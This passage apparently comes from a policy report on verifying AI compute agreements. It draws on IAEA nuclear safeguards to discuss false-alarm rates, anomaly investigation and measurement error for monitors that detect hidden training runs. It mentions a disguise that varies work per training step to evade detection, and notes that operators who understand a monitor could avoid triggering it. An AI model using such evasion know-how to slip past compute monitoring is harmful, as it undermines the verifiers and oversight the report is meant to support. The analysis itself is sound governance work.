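Here c is the share of checks in which there is cheating, d is the chance that the monitor detects it, and f is the chance of an alarm when there is no cheating.

The values for d and f come from building-meter simulations by Kimpson and colleagues. Over a full day, their test detected 87 per cent of the training runs that used the most effective disguise, which varied the amount of work in each training step. In small-scale training, this disguise nearly doubled the computing needed to reach the same result. The test raised three false alarms in 2,000 days, a rate of 0.15 per cent. The next table uses these figures and also shows the effect of a 1 per cent false-alarm rate.

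| Site-days with hidden training | True alarms, if f = 0.15% | True alarms, if f = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 98% | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 85% | 47% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 0.9% |

Within each column, the monitor is equally accurate in every row. If one site-day in ten involves hidden training, an alarm is almost certainly true. If only one in 10,000 does, about 19 alarms in 20 are false, even at the lower false-alarm rate. Nobody knows which row applies, because an effective agreement would deter cheating and successful cheating would not appear in the statistics.

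The table assumes that the verifier starts a new test each day. Kimpson and colleagues designed their test to run continuously while keeping the total chance of a false alarm at an honest site below 0.1 per cent. This guarantee assumes that a false alarm in one window does not make a false alarm in another more likely. A site that serves customers in regular batches could break this assumption by producing the same misleading pattern every night.

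Lyman argues that nuclear inspectors should accept more false alarms in return for a better chance of detection, as people do at airport security. This makes sense if alarms are easy to check. A bag search takes a few minutes, but the fabrication plant on the Japanese site spent about $100 million resolving a discrepancy in its plutonium accounts.

### An anomaly is a reason to investigate

The IAEA distinguishes a mismatch from a finding that a state has broken its agreement. A discrepancy is an inconsistency between records, or between records and what inspectors observe. If it involves a significant difference in the inventory, the agency treats it as a possible anomaly, an unusual condition that might result from diversion or misuse. Refusing inspectors access or tampering with their equipment can also count as an anomaly. Inspectors then look for an explanation, and the agency's board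 decides on any action over possible non-compliance.

Kimpson proposes treating an AI alarm in the same way. The signature check flagged every window of a training run that discarded all its updates, so an alarm does not prove that the operator trained a model. An alarm may also come from an honest operator who made a mistake or needed to depart from the declared work.

Investigations can take years. At the Japanese fabrication plant, the MUF had grown to about 69 kg by 1994. Plutonium powder was sticking to the equipment, and the operator had installed instruments to measure it in place. Those measurements were uncertain by about 15 per cent, or more than 10 kg, so the IAEA still could not rule out the loss of one significant quantity. It wanted the operator to cut open the sealed work chambers and recover the powder.

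The operator resisted until the Washington-based Nuclear Control Institute made the dispute public in 1994. By November 1996 the operator had replaced equipment and said that the material unaccounted for (MUF) was below 10 kg. Lyman sees such delays as a sign that the IAEA is too reluctant to treat unresolved discrepancies as violations.

The powder was still there to recover. A completed computation may leave a model file, logs or witnesses, but it leaves no material that an inspector can weigh. An AI agreement would therefore need to require operators to keep records before an alarm occurs and to produce them by set deadlines.

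### What each level of error can support

Even a measurement with a large error can help a verifier choose where to inspect. In the bottom row of the alarm table, only about 5 per cent of alarms are true at the lower false-alarm rate, but an inspection after an alarm would still be about 550 times more likely to find hidden training than a random one. A power estimate that is wrong by a factor of two could still show which sites are large enough to deserve attention. The verifier should also make some random inspections, because an operator who knows how the monitor works might avoid triggering it.

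Before a verifier can question a declaration, both sides must have agreed on the measurement's error. If the verifier's estimate for the one-gigawatt H100 site has a standard deviation of 10 per cent, it can reliably detect only undeclared work above 3.3 × 10²⁷ operations. That is too imprecise to enforce a limit of 10²⁶, but a mismatch above the detection threshold would still justify asking for job logs or re-running some of the work. With a standard deviation of 0.3 per cent, the verifier could take the same steps over an undeclared run at the limit. A satisfactory answer should close the matter without a finding of wrongdoing.

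Before accusing a state of a breach, the verifier has to show that the calculated error is small even after including shared calibration errors and the operator's freedom to change the work, and has to rule out equipment faults. If the agreement requires every job to be declared, strong evidence of undeclared computing could then be enough. If it bans only training above a limit, the verifier also has to show that the work was training and belonged to a single run, using evidence such as the operator's records, a recovered model or a witness.
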